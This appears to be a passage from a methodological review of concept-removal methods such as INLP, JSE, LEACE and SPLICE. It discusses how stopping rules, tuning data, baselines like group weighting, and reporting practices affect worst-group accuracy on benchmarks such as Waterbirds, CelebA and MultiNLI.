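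Suppose a slanted projection changes a clean classifier's effective weights from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), as in the earlier example. If bird and background are each +1 or −1, a waterbird scores 0.16 on water and 1.12 on land. The classifier still gets both right, but the background now has a large effect on the score.

Another common rule is to stop when a probe can no longer predict the concept. Holstege and colleagues used a statistical test for this in their 2024 comparison. On MultiNLI at a training correlation of 0.7, INLP's average accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 83.7% for the standard classifier, and worst-group accuracy was also nearly the same. At 0.8, INLP's average fell to 66.6%, while the standard classifier's was 80.5%.

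INLP therefore seems to have removed very little at 0.7 and far too much at 0.8. The standard error at 0.8 was 4.5 points over five runs, so the standard deviation between runs was about 10 points. One explanation is that the test stopped INLP early in some runs and late in others. Reporting the number of rounds in each run would show whether this happened.

### What tuning rewards

The data used to choose a method's settings can matter as much as the stopping rule. Suppose the validation data keep a correlation of 0.9 and a removal method has two settings:

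| Setting | Majority groups | Minority groups | Average, validation data | Average, balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak removal | 98% | 60% | 94.2% | 79% |
| Strong removal | 92% | 88% | 91.6% | 90% |

An experimenter who tunes on average validation accuracy will choose the weak removal, because keeping the shortcut helps with nine out of ten pictures, whereas one who tunes on worst-group accuracy will choose the strong removal. A method can therefore fail on a test set without the correlation simply because the experimenter tuned it in a way that kept the correlation.

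Tuning by worst-group accuracy requires concept labels for the validation data, and it favours settings that happen to score well on a small group. In the SPLICE experiments, Holstege and colleagues chose the penalty by worst-group validation accuracy. At a correlation of 0.9, 83 of the 3,332 training comments in the toxicity data were toxic and German. If the 446 validation comments had the same proportions, about 11 of them were in this group, and misclassifying one more would lower the group's accuracy by about 9 points.

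A compromise is to weight every group equally instead of focusing on the one with the lowest accuracy. JSE does this in the tests that decide whether a direction belongs to the concept or the task. When Holstege and colleagues replaced the equal weights with an average over the validation examples, JSE's average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell at high correlations between the concept and the task label.

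JSE also has a setting that corrects for one label being easier to predict than the other. In toy data with an easy concept and a hard task, JSE lost accuracy at a correlation of 0.9 without this correction but not with it. The same method can therefore look fragile or robust depending on this setting, which many users would leave at its default of zero.

Reusing settings can also affect a comparison. In the 2024 experiments, Holstege and colleagues chose all settings at a correlation of 0.9 and kept them at the other correlations. After applying JSE, INLP or RLACE, they refitted the classifier with the learning rate and penalty that worked best for the standard classifier. Reusing settings saves work and treats these methods alike, but the theorem about refitting shows that the penalty alone can change a ranking.

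### Baselines that use the same labels

A removal method that beats other removal methods may still be a poor way to make a classifier robust. It needs concept labels, and with them an experimenter could simply train the final layer differently. Holstege and colleagues compared JSE with four such alternatives, all applied to the last layer of networks already trained on correlated data:

- Group weighting samples the training data so that all combinations of task and concept label are equally common.
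- Group DRO, introduced earlier, minimises the loss in the worst group.
- Subsampling shrinks every group to the size of the smallest.
- Just train twice (JTT) gives more weight to examples that a first classifier got wrong, and needs concept labels only for validation.

These are forms of last-layer retraining, which works like refitting but without projecting anything out. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on uncorrelated test sets, with standard errors over five runs in brackets.

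| Method | Waterbirds, 0.9 | Waterbirds, 0.95 | CelebA, 0.9 | CelebA, 0.95 | MultiNLI, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | 87.8 (0.4) | 83.3 (1.5) | 74.4 (1.5) | 71.1 (1.8) | 63.4 (1.3) |
| Group weighting | 87.6 (0.2) | 86.4 (1.0) | 77.9 (0.9) | 76.2 (1.3) | 68.8 (1.3) |
| Group DRO | 85.9 (0.6) | 85.1 (0.9) | 75.8 (1.1) | 69.4 (2.9) | 64.0 (1.3) |
| Subsampling | 78.3 (1.2) | 75.4 (1.0) | 75.5 (0.9) | 74.6 (2.0) | 65.1 (1.9) |
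| JTT | 74.9 (1.9) | 62.7 (1.3) | 63.4 (2.9) | 50.2 (3.1) | 55.2 (2.6) |

JSE was clearly the best removal method on Waterbirds and CelebA. It matched group weighting on Waterbirds at 0.9 but did worse everywhere else in the table. The gap was 5.3 points on MultiNLI and 5.1 on CelebA at 0.95, each between two and three standard errors. Holstege and colleagues suspect that JSE does poorly at 0.95 because so few examples break the correlation.

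Group weighting is simpler and at least as good for someone who only wants accuracy on these benchmarks. Holstege and colleagues reply that JSE's main purpose is interpretability, whereas the alternatives are designed only for accuracy on new data. The distinction is fair, because group weighting leaves the concept in the representation, where a later probe could detect someone's gender. But a paper that justifies removal by its accuracy should also report results for group weighting.

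The ranking can reverse when concept labels are scarce. Holstege and colleagues repeated the comparison with labels for only 1,500, 1,000 or 500 pictures. JSE needs these labels only to find the concept's directions, so its task classifier can be trained on all the pictures. The group-based alternatives could use only the labelled pictures. On CelebA, with 1,500 or 1,000 labels, group weighting and subsampling had higher worst-group accuracy than JSE, but with 500 labels they had lower. The results varied a lot between runs.

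Group weighting did better than JSE when a second concept was added. In the CelebA experiment with sex and glasses, group weighting used all eight combinations of hair colour, sex and glasses. Its worst-group accuracy over the groups defined by hair colour and glasses was 78.7%, compared with 69.0% after JSE had removed both concepts. This comparison includes the group of 30 people mentioned earlier, and the difference has a standard error of about 4 points.

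Group weighting can also fail, as the toy data show. In these data, the underlying features are correlated and each label is a noisy function of its own feature, so equalising the four label groups does not make the features independent. At a feature correlation of 0.8, group weighting reached about 86% accuracy in the minority groups but only 78% in the majority groups, the same kind of reversal that LEACE produced on Waterbirds. JSE did better on these data. A benchmark that changes how features occur together can therefore favour a different method from one that changes only group sizes.

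Later papers also need such baselines. The SPLICE experiments compare SPLICE with LEACE and SAL, so they cannot show whether it beats group weighting. In Pont and Garth's 2026 results, TCR-DIS followed by LEACE reached 74.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at the original correlation of 0.95. Group weighting reached 86.4% at that correlation in 2024, but it used a network trained on the bird task, whereas Pont and Garth's network was not. Ranking the two methods would require testing them on the same vectors.

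### What to report

These choices can be stated briefly. The table does so for two of the experiments above.

| Item | Waterbirds, JSE paper | Bias in Bios (professors), SPLICE paper |
|---|---|---|
| Test distribution | uncorrelated, 5,796 pictures | uncorrelated, 25,000 biographies |
| Training correlations | 0.5 to 0.9, some methods also 0.95 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Final layer | refitted with a fixed penalty | refitted with a tuned penalty |
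| Tuning data | training correlation kept, settings chosen at 0.9 | training correlation kept, penalty chosen by worst-group accuracy |
| Baselines | standard training, other removal methods, four last-layer alternatives | LEACE and SAL |
| Runs | 5 | 3 |

Readers need to know the size of every group in the test set, as well as whether the distribution is uncorrelated, to interpret the average accuracy and judge the sampling error in the worst group's accuracy. They need the same information about the validation set if the experimenter tuned on group accuracy.

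Results at a single correlation can mislead. On MultiNLI with a correlation of 0.7, LEACE left average and worst-group accuracy within half a point of the standard classifier's, but at 0.9 it raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points. Results at 0.5 are also useful because they show how much an edit lowers accuracy when there is no shortcut to remove.

Experimenters who refit the final layer should report the regularization penalty and the stopping rule, and should refit the unedited classifier in the same way. If they keep a language model frozen, they should report which layers they edited. The main baselines are the unedited classifier and one trained with group weighting, using the same labels.

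Readers need to know what each run repeated to interpret the number of seeds. Holstege and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for each seed, from training the network to choosing the penalty, which captures more of the uncertainty than refitting only the last layer. When several methods edit the same networks, papers should also report the differences between methods within each run. In the full Bias in Bios results after refitting, the four average accuracies lie within 0.2 points of each other, although each has a standard error of more than a point. The methods therefore probably share most of the variation, so comparing them within runs would make much smaller effects detectable than comparing their separate averages.
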